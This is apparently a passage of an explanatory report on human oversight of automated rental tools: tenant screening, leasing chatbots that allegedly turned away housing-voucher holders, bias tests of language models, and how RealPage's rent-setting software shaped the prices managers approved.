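People who forecast poorly may still be able to check facts well. In the European experiment, reviewers had to predict who would add up numbers quickly or return money, and they would usually have done better to trust the model. But many screening mistakes are factual, such as attributing another person's conviction to an applicant, which a reviewer can catch by comparing two dates of birth. A landlord could therefore distrust her manager's hunches about who will pay and still want the manager to check every match. Neither experiment included a mistaken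 identity, so neither shows how reliably people catch one.

Human judgment may also have advantages that an experiment with six fixed characteristics can't capture. Participants told the European researchers that they could assess a candidate's particular situation better than the AI. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a German research institute, calls human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. In housing, such a case might be an applicant whose unpaid rent dates from a hospital stay. A score based on court and credit records would not include the hospital stay, but a doctor's letter might be enough for a person to resolve the question.

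### People discriminate too

Giving people more say over recommendations helps only if they use it fairly. The traditional way to check is a paired test, in which two testers with similar circumstances but different races, for example, approach the same landlord. Because the testers differ mainly in race, consistently treating them differently is good evidence of discrimination. In 2005 paired tests by Ross and Turner, cited by So, Black renters got worse terms, including on security deposits.

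More recent evidence from undercover callers is less rigorous. *Nation's largest landlord accused of Section 8 discrimination in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an investigation of the landlord Greystar by a watchdog group, Housing Rights Initiative. Callers posing as renters asked ordinary questions about an apartment, then asked whether they could pay with a housing voucher. The group recorded 114 alleged violations in six states and Washington, DC, including 53 in California, which has banned landlords from refusing vouchers since 2020. One employee in Pasadena answered, "I was told we do not do that here." Greystar says it trains its staff and expects them to obey the law.

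These calls had no comparison caller, and the 114 refusals can't be turned into a rate without the total number of calls. The calls do show employees turning people away before any software had screened them. The Pasadena answer also suggests that at least some staff were passing on an instruction, in which case their own attitudes may have had little to do with the refusals.

The Los Angeles Times' *A Section 8 tenant is filing dozens of $100,000 lawsuits* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which 54% of Los Angeles landlords discriminated against voucher holders. That figure probably depends heavily on what the researchers counted as a refusal. One agent in the lawsuits wrote only that she would need to ask the owners, and the two sides disagree about whether such replies are discrimination.

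Fixed criteria are appealing because a rule that requires a certain income treats two applicants with that income alike, whatever the leasing agent thinks of them. Without fixed criteria, decisions can be prejudiced. According to So, small landlords in the four-city research judged applicants by how clean their children and homes looked, and often openly associated certain races and genders with less desirable tenants. In the European experiment, the fair AI made choices more even between men and women but didn't remove bias by nationality, perhaps because it could only advise and the professionals still had their own preferences.

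A uniform rule can also disadvantage Black and Hispanic renters because, as So points out, they are overrepresented in eviction and criminal records. If a landlord rejects everyone with such a record, a prejudiced agent has less room to discriminate, but these applicants may still face more rejections than before. Whether the rule helps them overall depends on how prejudiced the agents were and how well the records predict anything relevant to a tenancy.

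Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied a change in how Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decides which homeless people should get housing help first. Until 2020, county workers ranked people using a long interview, which tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients. White clients also got help at higher rates. The county then introduced an algorithm that uses administrative records to predict events such as a jail stay or repeated emergency-room visits.

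The new scores had a similar distribution across racial groups, and decisions followed them more closely than before. Both Black and white clients received more help, but the racial gap didn't shrink. Workers had assessed some people with a backup questionnaire, mainly because the county had too little data on them, and the remaining gap was among these people. White clients were about twice as likely to get this second assessment, and the county used the higher of the two scores. Cheng and colleagues found no evidence of a racial gap among people assessed by the algorithm alone.

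This doesn't show that the workers were prejudiced. Strict eligibility rules left them little discretion, and some of the gap reflected differences in veteran status and chronic homelessness, which affect who qualifies. The agency was also allocating help by need, whereas a private landlord wants tenants who will pay. Still, a similar disparity could persist among a landlord's applicants if screening software treats everyone alike but staff offer a second look mostly to one kind of applicant. Assessing whether human review is fair therefore requires looking at who gets it as well as what the reviewers decide.

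Another argument for human review doesn't depend on people being less biased than software. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An applicant can explain herself to a manager and ask for reasons. That has some value even if the manager still rejects her, though for most applicants it is surely worth less than a correct decision.

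### Why reviewers let mistakes through

A reviewer may fail to correct a wrong recommendation because they lack the information to notice it, the authority to change it, or an incentive to do so.

Lack of information, as in the Connecticut manager's case, is the easiest of these to recognize. But the eviction results in So's experiment suggest that more information helps only reviewers who understand it and are willing to use it.

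A reviewer may know that something is wrong but lack the authority to correct it. Dillon Forst describes what may be such a case in CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent a home* (2026). He and his wife applied for an apartment in San Diego County, received an approval email and signed the lease documents, but verifying their income dragged on. Forst, who had been a licensed mortgage banker for eight years, checked the income calculations himself. An employee acknowledged a calculation error, but the problem remained unresolved, and the adviser helping the couple with their housing search asked why.

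This is one applicant's account, in an opinion piece, and the landlord's side is missing. Forst couldn't inspect the software, and nothing he describes shows that it made the error. He also can't know why the employee didn't fix it. But an employee who admits a mistake and leaves it in place probably isn't allowed to correct it, and a better-designed screen would not have changed that.

Staff may lack the authority to overrule a recommendation in practice, even where the rules grant it. When the European researchers interviewed 13 of their participants, professionals said they represented their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, even when company policy conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A leasing agent who is told only that they may overrule a recommendation "where appropriate" may reasonably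 conclude that it is safest never to do so.

Incentives are harder to see, because what is good for the landlord may be bad for the employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty apartment costs the owner $65 a day and that rejecting an applicant means two more weeks of vacancy, which cost $910. The software recommends rejection. After reading the file, the agent thinks this applicant is five percentage points more likely than the next one to be evicted, which would cost the owner $8,000. The extra risk costs $400 on average, so the owner would gain $510 by accepting. But if the agent accepts the applicant and the tenant stops paying, the record will show that she overrode the software, whereas nobody will blame her for the two weeks of vacancy if she follows the recommendation.

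If another qualified applicant is waiting, rejecting the first costs the owner almost nothing, so even a manager with full authority has little financial reason to spend half an hour checking a doubtful record. Wrongly flagged applicants may therefore get the least attention in tight markets, where they have the fewest other places to go. Commissions, however, can give staff a reason to approve applicants. WinnResidential feared this when it withheld the records from its on-site staff.

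Some landlords may also prefer not to examine recommendations closely. In interviews cited by So, independent landlords wanted to keep full discretion over their property but also wanted a screening service to decide for them, because screening takes time and money. The four-city study points to another motive, which is that landlords who leave the decision to software can more plausibly deny having broken fair housing law.

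Experience won't necessarily correct any of this. A manager who accepts a tenant against the software's advice finds out within months if the tenant defaults, but she never learns whether an applicant she rejected would have paid on time, because that person rents elsewhere. If she always follows the software, she may go her whole career without discovering that one of its recommended rejections was wrong. The European professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

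## What happens when no person reviews a rental inquiry or application?

When no person reviews inquiries, most renters get a quick answer, but some may lose an apartment before anyone in the leasing office knows they asked about it. In the two best-documented American disputes, the software allegedly followed a landlord's instructions to reject renters with housing vouchers.

### From first message to viewing

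A leasing chatbot receives a renter's message through the building's website or a listing site, identifies the topic and replies. Simpler chatbots choose from prewritten answers. Newer ones use a language model to write a reply based on the landlord's instructions and information about the building. An AI agent can also act on the conversation, such as by scheduling a viewing.

Some tools ask renters qualifying questions before they can book a viewing. *Housing Discrimination Complaint* (2024), which the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and two Pennsylvania organizations filed against the software company Tenant Turner, describes one such process. The landlord picks questions from a list, and the software scores each renter's answers from 1 to 10. A renter who scores 6 or more can book a viewing, while one who scores 5 learns that she doesn't qualify.

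The conversation may also end with a promise that someone will call back, or with an answer that makes the renter give up. If she gives up, staff may see only another inquiry that went no further. She is also unlikely to get an adverse-action notice, because the refusal is based on her own answers and nobody has ordered a consumer report.

### Harbor Group's leasing chatbot

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent at Northgate Crossing, a complex that Harbor Group manages in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. An AI leasing assistant from the software company PERQ told her that Harbor would not accept the voucher. She went to Open Communities, a local fair housing nonprofit.

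Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes a preprogrammed assistant that detected renters with vouchers and told them about a blanket ban on vouchers. The group began investigating Harbor's other buildings in February 2023. The investigation covered 99 properties according to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024), and more than 100 according to Open Communities (2024). WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports over 100 automated replies that turned away people asking about vouchers. None of these sources gives the number of inquiries the investigators sent, so we can't calculate a refusal rate.

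Open Communities and Richardson sued Harbor, PERQ and others in federal court on September 25, 2023. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) quotes their claim that the companies had "intentionally employed" the system to communicate the ban. Illinois law prohibits refusing tenants because of their source of income, but the Fair Housing Act doesn't mention vouchers. The plaintiffs therefore argued that the ban had a disparate impact by race, since 85% of voucher holders in the Chicago area are Black.

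On January 23, 2024, the judge signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, according to the docket in Law360's *Harbor Group International*. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes its terms. Harbor agreed not to deny voucher applicants housing solely because of their source of income. It also agreed to report its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply chatbots that unlawfully deny housing to voucher holders, and Open Communities was to help write the chatbots' new replies. The defendants admitted nothing, the payment is confidential, and no court ruled on the allegations.

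A person reading every message might not have helped Richardson. If the ban was company policy, as she alleged, a leasing agent might have repeated it, as the Greystar employee in Pasadena seems to have done. In a similar dispute, the D.C. Attorney General's office announced a settlement over alleged discrimination against voucher holders at the Adams View apartments. The settlement was with the building's owners and managers and with Entrata, a property software company that ran its outside leasing call center. Entrata must now review its clients in every jurisdiction that bans such discrimination. Someone who checks individual replies can catch a chatbot that misstates the landlord's policy, but an unlawful policy has to be reviewed by someone who can change it.

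### Tenant Turner's voucher switch

Tenant Turner let landlords choose whether to receive inquiries from people with government vouchers. If a landlord declined them, according to the complaint, the listing showed the property as unavailable to tenants with vouchers, and the software would not book a viewing for anyone who reported having one. Tenant Turner allegedly offered this choice even in cities that prohibit it.

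The National Fair Housing Alliance ran paired tests, first in Washington, DC, in 2019. On December 21, 2021, two testers asked about the same rental in Charlotte, North Carolina. The tester who said she would pay with a voucher got a screen that began with "Sorry", while the one who said he had a job got an email inviting him to schedule a viewing. Across a dozen cities and towns, 45 testers with vouchers failed to book, and 44 of them saw a "Sorry" screen.

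The testers chose listings that already excluded vouchers, so their results show that the switch worked, not how many landlords used it. The group also checked every listing on the site in five separate months between August 2022 and March 2023 and counted more than 4,005 with the restriction. Some were in places where refusing vouchers is legal, but others were in 54 localities that protect renters' source of income. The complaint doesn't give the total number of listings, so the share with the restriction is unknown.

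Tenant Turner had faced the same accusation before. WBUR's *Tenant screening software firms fined $100K for discriminating against Section 8 recipients* (2022) reports that the company and its partner Buildium agreed to pay Massachusetts $100,000 and remove a feature that let managers automatically reject voucher holders and people with criminal records. According to the later complaint, the settlement also banned "auto-archiving" renters because they had a voucher, but Tenant Turner kept the voucher switch outside Massachusetts.

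The second dispute ended on July 1, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026) says Tenant Turner had removed the functions that could filter voucher holders out of self-scheduling. The company also agreed to pay the three groups $85,000 and to require new advertisers to certify that they follow fair housing law. It admitted no wrongdoing and denies that anyone used its platform to discriminate against voucher holders.

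In its defense, Tenant Turner says voucher holders could still contact landlords directly. Some may have done so, but a renter who reads that a property is not available to her has little reason to call. By September 2023 the message had changed, and two testers in Philadelphia read only that they couldn't automatically schedule a showing because of one or more of the property's requirements. The new message was less discouraging but also less informative. The listings still mentioned vouchers, so a careful renter could guess the reason. Otherwise, she would have had to compare her result with someone else's to work it out.

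### Do language models treat renters differently?

Neither dispute depended on a language model's own assessment of a renter. If a landlord uses a model to choose whom to answer or how to rank applicants, the model could discriminate without anyone having set a rule.

Researchers can check for this with a version of the paired test. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, includes a rental example in which a teacher with good credit and references applies for an apartment whose rent is more than the teacher's monthly income. The researchers ask the model whether the landlord should approve the application, changing only the applicant's age, race and gender. No comparable test of landlords' decisions seems to exist for the models of 2025 and 2026, so the recent evidence comes from related questions.

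The closest is about dialect. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 statements and wrote each in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They put the statements into a tenant-screening prompt, among others, and measured how strongly ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) expected positive or negative adjectives to follow. The measure for each adjective is

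q = score after the dialect version − score after the Standard American version,

where the score is the logarithm of the word's probability, adjusted for its length. Suppose a model gives "risky" a score of −6.0 after a statement in Pidgin and −6.3 after the same statement in Standard American English. Then q is 0.3, which makes the word about 35% more likely after Pidgin.

All ten models associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and the associations were generally most negative for Pidgin. In tenant screening, Nigerian Standard English did better than Standard American English, so the models don't penalize everything Nigerian. Dialect bias matters for leasing chatbots because renters write to them in their own words. But a shift in word probabilities may be too small to change a decision, and the models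 made no decisions in the study. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

Tests that vary renters' names have found smaller differences. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) on requests from 150 invented New York renters, each with a pool of 120 real listings. Only identity cues changed, such as the renter's name or the mention of a voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the exception, Claude Opus 5 recommended apartments that were $27.60 a month cheaper when the request mentioned a voucher, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

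Lo tested which apartments a model recommends to a renter, not which renters it recommends to a landlord. The result also applies only when the model chooses from a fixed list. When a renter asks an open question about where to live, models can steer people of different races to different neighborhoods. According to Lo, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) audited seven models in four cities and found that this steering varied considerably by city.

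Hiring studies suggest that a result for one model may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired résumés to fourteen models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. No other model favored White-sounding names, and the direction of the bias changed in later models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only the names in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated people one by one or ranked them against each other mattered about as much as who they were. A landlord whose software ranks applicants therefore can't rely on a test in which the model rated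 people one by one.

Recent models probably don't treat renters very differently because of a name alone, though dialect is a more serious worry. None of these tests would have caught the alleged bans at Harbor or on Tenant Turner's site, because those came from a landlord's choices. To find such a ban, a tester has to message the same chatbot that renters use, with the landlord's settings in place.

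### What automation does well

A renter who works during the day may only have time to look for an apartment when the leasing office is closed. A chatbot can answer her at midnight and book a viewing before someone else takes the unit. It can also ask everyone the same questions.

Handing a question to a person can also hurt the renter who asked it. In an opinion piece for Multifamily Dive, Jinbo Chen, founder of the leasing technology company Valis Residential, imagines two people asking about the same apartment on a Saturday. The first asks about the balcony and immediately gets photos, the price and an application link. The second asks about wheelchair access, and the chatbot says a leasing agent will reply on Monday, but by then the apartment has been rented. Chen calls this disparate impact. Whether a court would agree depends on the facts, but the delay falls on people who ask about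 disabilities.

Chen proposes giving everyone the same booking and application links in the same conversation. This seems right, and the chatbot could book the viewing at once and still pass the question about the doorway to someone who can measure it. Chen would also have the chatbot refer no sensitive questions to staff, which is harder to accept if it would then have to guess whether a wheelchair fits.

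Automation also leaves better evidence than a phone call does. A chatbot can keep a full transcript, and Chen points out that a fair housing group can send it dozens of test inquiries in an afternoon. Such records can matter in court. *The next frontier of fair housing risk*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that messages sent before an application can become central to an investigation. This warning applies to human agents too, but they rarely keep a transcript.

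The same consistency also spreads mistakes. A setting that wrongly turns away voucher holders can do so at a hundred buildings, affecting far more people than one leasing agent who makes the same mistake.

### Refusals that renters can't detect

Automation is easiest to justify where the renter will notice a mistake and someone can fix it cheaply.

| What the software does | Possible mistake | Would the renter notice? | Can someone fix it? |
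|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about parking | Quotes the wrong fee | Yes, when she sees the lease | Yes, with a correction |
| Books a viewing | Gives two people the same time | Yes, on arrival | Yes, with another appointment |
| Passes a question to staff | The answer comes too late | She notices the wait, but not that others got instant replies | Only while the unit is vacant |
| Tells her she doesn't qualify | Applies a wrong or unlawful criterion | Only if she knows the criterion and the law | Only while the unit is vacant |
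| Puts her inquiry at the bottom of a list | Nobody replies | Probably not | Only if someone looks through the list |

The last mistake is overlooking a better option, which can happen without any refusal or bias. For 39% of the apartments that models recommended in Lo's test, the same list included another that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The better one typically cost $900 a month less. When the models chose from ten suitable apartments, the cheapest appeared in 93.7% of answers, but with eighty it appeared in only 53.5%. A renter who sees five reasonable suggestions has no reason to suspect that the model missed a better one. If models make this mistake as often with a long list of inquiries, which nobody seems to have tested, they may overlook good tenants of every background, and neither the tenants nor the landlord would find out.

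Court records are a poor guide to how often people are turned down without knowing why. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, and this was the main obstacle in only 7% of them. Stewart warns that the figure may be low because people who don't know why they were turned down may never sue. Richardson could complain because the chatbot had told her that her voucher was the problem.

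## How does rent-setting software shape the price a manager approves?

Managers who can change a recommended rent still start from the software's number, and the software's settings determine how much work it takes to choose a different one.

RealPage, a Texas company and the largest US provider of revenue management software, makes the best-documented products. The federal government and a group of states sued it in August 2024 under antitrust law, partly over its use of nonpublic competitor data. Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from the Department of Justice's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) and its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains a proposed settlement. The complaint gives only the plaintiffs' account, and no trial tested the allegations against RealPage because the company agreed to settle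 in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, as the news organization ProPublica reported. Neither side disputes that a landlord may reject a recommended rent.

### From forecast to recommended rent

RealPage's main product, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), recommends rents by floor plan, a group of similar apartments such as all the one-bedrooms in a building. For each floor plan, the landlord chooses a "sustainable capacity", the number of apartments it wants leased.

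This occupancy target partly determines the price, and a landlord may profit from setting it below full occupancy. A landlord with 100 apartments who leases 98 of them at $2,000 collects $196,000 a month. Leasing only 95 would bring in more at any rent above about $2,063. According to a 2022 ProPublica investigation, RealPage's chief executive told investors in 2017 that a client that had aimed for 97% or 98% occupancy in some markets switched to 95% and saw its revenue rise by 3% to 4%. A manager who checks the daily price but never looks at the target does not review that choice.

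AIRM relies on three models, as the Department of Justice describes them:

- AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment at the building.
- AI Supply I predicts how likely a current tenant is to renew an expiring lease, before the landlord has approved a rent for the renewal.
- AI Supply II predicts the same thing once the landlord has approved that rent.

Here is a much simplified example with invented numbers. A landlord wants 95 of its 100 one-bedrooms leased, and 95 are. Twenty of those leases are about to expire. AI Supply I estimates that each tenant has a 60% chance of renewing, so the landlord can expect to need eight new leases. The manager then approves renewal offers with steep rent increases. AI Supply II takes those offers into account and estimates a 50% chance, so the landlord now needs ten.

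The software also estimates how many new leases each rent would bring. Suppose $2,040 would bring eight, $2,000 nine and $1,970 ten. The highest rent that fills the building is $2,040 before the manager approves the renewal offers and $1,970 afterwards. By charging existing tenants more, she has lowered the recommended rent for new ones, perhaps without realizing the two are connected.

AIRM repeats the calculation every night. RealPage retrains the models three or four times a year on millions of leases and applies the same learned parameters to clients across the country. Managers can't easily check those parameters, but they can see some of the results. The Department of Justice quotes a 2020 email in which a landlord's employee described comparing available units, leases needed and forecast leases to "gut check the pricing recs".

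RealPage and the Department of Justice disagree about what makes the software's recommended rent go up or down. RealPage says in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) that the building's own supply and demand determine the direction, while rents elsewhere only help determine the size of the change. The Department of Justice alleges that the software recommended a new rent when rivals' rents moved, even if the building had enough tenants.

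### What the manager approved

Each morning, the property manager could accept the recommended rent for a floor plan, keep the previous day's rent, or enter a different one. She had the same three options for renewals.

After the manager entered a price for a floor plan, the software turned it into rents for individual apartments. It adjusted for features such as a view, how long the apartment had been empty, and when the new lease would end. If too many leases were already due to expire in the same month, the software raised the rent on a lease ending then so that renters would choose another length. The Department of Justice alleges that this last adjustment could only raise the rent.

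If a manager approved $2,040 for one-bedrooms, her leasing staff might therefore quote $2,115 for a 12-month lease on the sixth floor. The same adjustments applied if she had overridden the recommendation, so overriding every floor-plan price would not have given her full control over what renters paid.

### Why agreeing took less effort

RealPage asked managers to review the day's recommendations by 9:30 a.m. According to the Department of Justice, a manager could accept all of them at once but had to reject them one at a time and write a reason for each. Keeping yesterday's rent also required a reason. The manager had to name something the model could not account for, such as renovations in the building, and could not simply prefer another price.

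Requiring a reason for rejecting a recommendation may stop a manager from cutting the rent out of nervousness or to favor a renter she likes, and it leaves a record that someone can check later. But managers didn't have to explain accepting one, so a manager in a hurry could save time only by agreeing. One client complained to RealPage that the design made it "hard to do anything but" take the recommendations.

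The written reasons went to a pricing advisor, a RealPage employee who reviewed the prices each morning. Some landlords instead used their own revenue managers, whom RealPage had trained and certified. If the advisor disagreed with a rejection, the dispute went to the regional manager, typically the property manager's boss.

In a statement responding to its critics, RealPage (2024) says that its customers have "100% discretion" and "are never punished for declining recommendations". RealPage's customer is the landlord, so this can be true even if the landlord's employee has to justify declining a recommendation to her boss. An employee who expects to have to do so may override only the prices she is surest are wrong, which would prevent some bad overrides and some good ones.

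Landlords who used the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to align leasing agents' commissions with that goal. Agents then had less to gain from cutting the rent to fill an apartment. Reducing the influence of on-site staff was partly the intention. Jeffrey Roper, a main designer of AIRM's predecessor, YieldStar, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the renters and had "way too much empathy", which was one reason to move pricing off-site.

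Auto-accept removed the manager's morning decision for changes within set limits. The Department of Justice alleges that the default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could change them or turn the feature off. For an apartment renting at $2,000, the software could move the rent by $60 in a day and $160 in a week without anyone approving the new price. A partial setting applied larger recommendations up to the limit, so with a 4% limit, a recommended increase of 5% became an increase of 4%. Because the limits restricted only how fast the rent changed, several permitted changes could add up to an increase that the manager would have questioned if she had seen it all at once.

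RealPage told its staff to confirm that auto-accept was on for new customers. If a landlord didn't want it, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, which would accept no changes. They then only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits. The eventual goal, according to internal training, was for clients to let the feature run with very wide limits, or "accept all recommendations". Publicly, however, RealPage warned customers in 2022 that agreeing with the model 100% of the time may be a sign of using it ineffectively.

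Even without auto-accept, the daily review may be short. RealPage's *Smarter Revenue Management for Multifamily Operations* promotes AIRM as a way to cut daily pricing reviews "from hours to minutes", while promising that customers "always have the final say". A manager who spends ten minutes on 30 floor plans has 20 seconds for each, which is enough to notice a strange number but probably not to find out where it came from.

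### Rules that favored higher rents

The software also applied built-in rules, which RealPage called guardrails, before the manager saw a recommendation. The Department of Justice alleges that these rules pushed rents up or limited cuts. RealPage has since agreed to remove or redesign several of them.

AIRM calculated a floor and a ceiling from the rents at competing buildings. It never recommended a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. If the range were $1,900 to $2,300, the manager would see a calculated rent of $1,850 as $1,900, but she would see $2,350 unchanged. She could still enter $1,850, but she would have to justify it as an override, and her screen would not show that AIRM had calculated the same figure.

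The sold-out rule applied once a floor plan reached its target. In the building with 100 one-bedrooms and a target of 95, AIRM would treat the floor plan as sold out with five apartments still empty. It would then recommend the highest rent among competing buildings, no matter how much lower the previous rent was. Until RealPage changed the rule in 2022, the rule used 95% of the highest rent the floor plan itself had recently achieved. RealPage at least considered changing the newer version too, because it made rents volatile and caused large increases. A manager would probably question a jump from $2,000 to $2,300, but with partial auto-accept at the default limits, the first $60 would have taken effect without her approval.

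A rule called revenue protection applied when AIRM predicted that a building would miss its leasing target. AIRM then lowered the target and recommended the most profitable rent for that smaller number of leases, rather than a rent low enough to attract the missing tenants. For example, if a landlord needed ten new tenants but AIRM predicted only seven at any rent above the floor, it would recommend the most profitable rent for seven, which could be higher than the current rent. Landlords could not turn this rule off.

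Another rule, the governor, compared the day's best price with the previous day's. AIRM recommended the new price if it would bring in more revenue. If it would bring in less, AIRM recommended the recent average, even though its calculation favored a different price.

In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill told RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because the recommended rents weren't falling much. RealPage explained that, by the model's estimate, leasing fewer units at higher prices would bring in more revenue. The landlord could see that the recommendation didn't fit the building's situation, but not which rule had produced it. Without knowing the rule, a manager can't tell a malfunction from a strategy she might want to reject.

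RealPage points out that its software recommends rent cuts as well as increases, and describes cuts as the routine recommendation for apartments that lease slowly. It also denies that the software ever recommends withholding vacant apartments from the market. That denial doesn't quite address the allegation about revenue protection, because a landlord can advertise an apartment at a rent that makes it unlikely to lease.

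### How often do managers accept the recommended rent?

The published figures range from below half to 95%:

- Managers adopted as many as 90% of recommendations, according to former RealPage employees whom ProPublica interviewed. One of them, the former executive Ryan Kimura, said property staff typically pushed back on 10% to 20%.
- In its 2022 answers to common questions, RealPage called it "common and expected" for customers to follow about 80% to 95% of recommendations over time.
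- The Department of Justice puts the average acceptance rate at 40% to 50% for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023.
- RealPage responded in 2024 that acceptance rates vary widely and are "far lower than has been falsely alleged", but gave no figure.

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. The government's figure uses RealPage's definition, which counts a recommendation as accepted if the final floor-plan price is within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. Kimura was talking about objections from property staff, some of which may not have changed the price after a call with the advisor. "As many as 90%" also sounds like the top of a range, while the government gives a national average.

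The definition matters a good deal. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060.

| Rent the manager chooses | Distance from the recommendation | Within 1%? | Within 2.5%? | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,060, as recommended | 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2,045 | 0.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2,030, half the increase | 1.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $2,000, no change | 2.9% | No | No | Yes |
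| $1,950, a cut | 5.3% | No | No | No |

The recommendation clearly influenced the manager who takes half the increase, yet RealPage's definition counts her as rejecting it. The 5% margin has the opposite problem. If most daily recommendations are for changes of less than 5%, a manager who ignores them and leaves the rent alone would usually fall within that margin. The 85% figure is therefore weaker evidence of the software's influence than it seems.

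The government's figure of 40% to 50% is probably the best of these because it has a stated definition and period and comes from a party that would have benefited from a higher number. It also fits RealPage's 2024 statement better than RealPage's 2022 estimate does. But it is an average over more than six years, and acceptance changed during that time. At a meeting in May 2021, a RealPage employee told landlords that acceptance had grown by 11% over the previous six months.

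If the figure is right, managers ended up more than 1% away from the recommendation at least half the time, so they don't seem to have followed it blindly. But we can't tell from this what they would have charged without the software. A manager who thinks an apartment is worth $1,900, sees a recommendation of $2,040 and settles on $1,980 has overridden the software but still charged $80 more because of it. In 2021, after apartment rents had risen by as much as 14.5%, Andrew Bowen, then a RealPage executive, said that very few property managers would be willing to raise rents by double digits in a single month "by doing it manually", ProPublica reported. His comment suggests the software's influence could be large, though he was promoting the product at the time and had an incentive to credit it.

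### When only one kind of change gets reviewed

Acceptance rates can also hide whether overrides raise or lower rents. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 50 to raise a rent by $50 and 50 to lower one by $50. If the landlord accepts them all, the average rent stays the same. But suppose the increases take effect automatically, while a person reviews the cuts and rejects half of them. The 50 increases add $2,500 and the 25 remaining cuts subtract $1,250, so the average rent across the 100 apartments rises by $12.50.

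| How the landlord handles the 100 recommendations | Acceptance rate | Change in average rent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 100% | $0 |
| Accepts every increase, rejects half the cuts | 75% | +$12.50 |
| Accepts every cut, rejects half the increases | 75% | −$12.50 |
| Rejects half of each | 50% | $0 |

In the second row, the manager could have changed any of the 100 prices, and each decision to reject a cut may have seemed reasonable at the time. Rents rise because she reviewed only the recommended cuts. A landlord who looked only at the acceptance rate could not distinguish this case from the third row, where rents fall by the same amount.

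The higher average isn't necessarily a mistake. If the 25 rejected cuts were bad recommendations, the landlord was right to reject them. But there were probably some bad increases among the other 50, and nobody looked for them.

Auto-accept doesn't have to favor increases, since a landlord can let small cuts through too. The same imbalance can arise without auto-accept if an owner dislikes cuts and asks about each one. On-site staff may lean the other way. ProPublica reported that leasing agents often wanted to lower the rent to fill a vacancy, so if they reviewed only the increases, the result might look more like the third row.

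### When an override improves the price

A manager can improve on the recommendation if she knows something that affects demand and isn't yet in the data. RealPage's examples include road construction, apartments that aren't ready to move into, building work on the property and a new complex opening across the street.

The usefulness of a manager's local knowledge depends on timing. If a nearby road has been closed for two months, fewer people have visited and applied, and the software's forecast may already reflect that. A manager who then takes another $100 off the rent for the noise may be counting the closure twice. If the road closes next Monday, the software has no data on the closure yet, so her knowledge is more useful.

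She also has to judge how large the effect will be. Suppose the software recommends $2,060 and she would rather keep the rent at $2,000. The extra $60 a month adds up to $720 over a one-year lease, while each empty day costs about $67. The higher rent therefore earns more if it delays the lease by less than about 11 days. If she expects the road closure to make that delay longer than 11 days, she has a good reason to override the recommendation.

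People can misjudge a price even when they know the local facts. During an early test of YieldStar at townhouses in Houston, the street behind them was closed for the construction of a grocery store. Leasing staff for the owner, Camden Property Trust, wanted to offer a discount. A consultant who worked with Camden told ProPublica that the software recommended an increase, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. Perhaps renters were looking forward to the store. This is a single success story from someone involved in the project, but a road closure is the first item on RealPage's own list of reasons to depart from the model.

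The outcome was less clear in a case near Dallas. When Nicole Lott's building started using YieldStar, the software found that similar buildings charged more and recommended steep increases. Leasing "slowed down to a crawl", she told ProPublica. She and her colleagues asked the division of their company that oversaw the software for a review, and the landlord then raised rents more gradually. Lott thought the staff had been right about some prices and might have been wrong about others. They could hardly have known for certain, because once an apartment rents at the lower price, nobody finds out whether it would have rented at the higher one.

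Managers sometimes reject the software's price because they have goals other than charging the market rent. After Hurricane Harvey hit Houston in 2017, displaced families needed apartments, and many landlords voluntarily capped their rents. RealPage gives this as an example of the landlord's expertise, but choosing to charge less than the market rent didn't require better information about demand than the software had.

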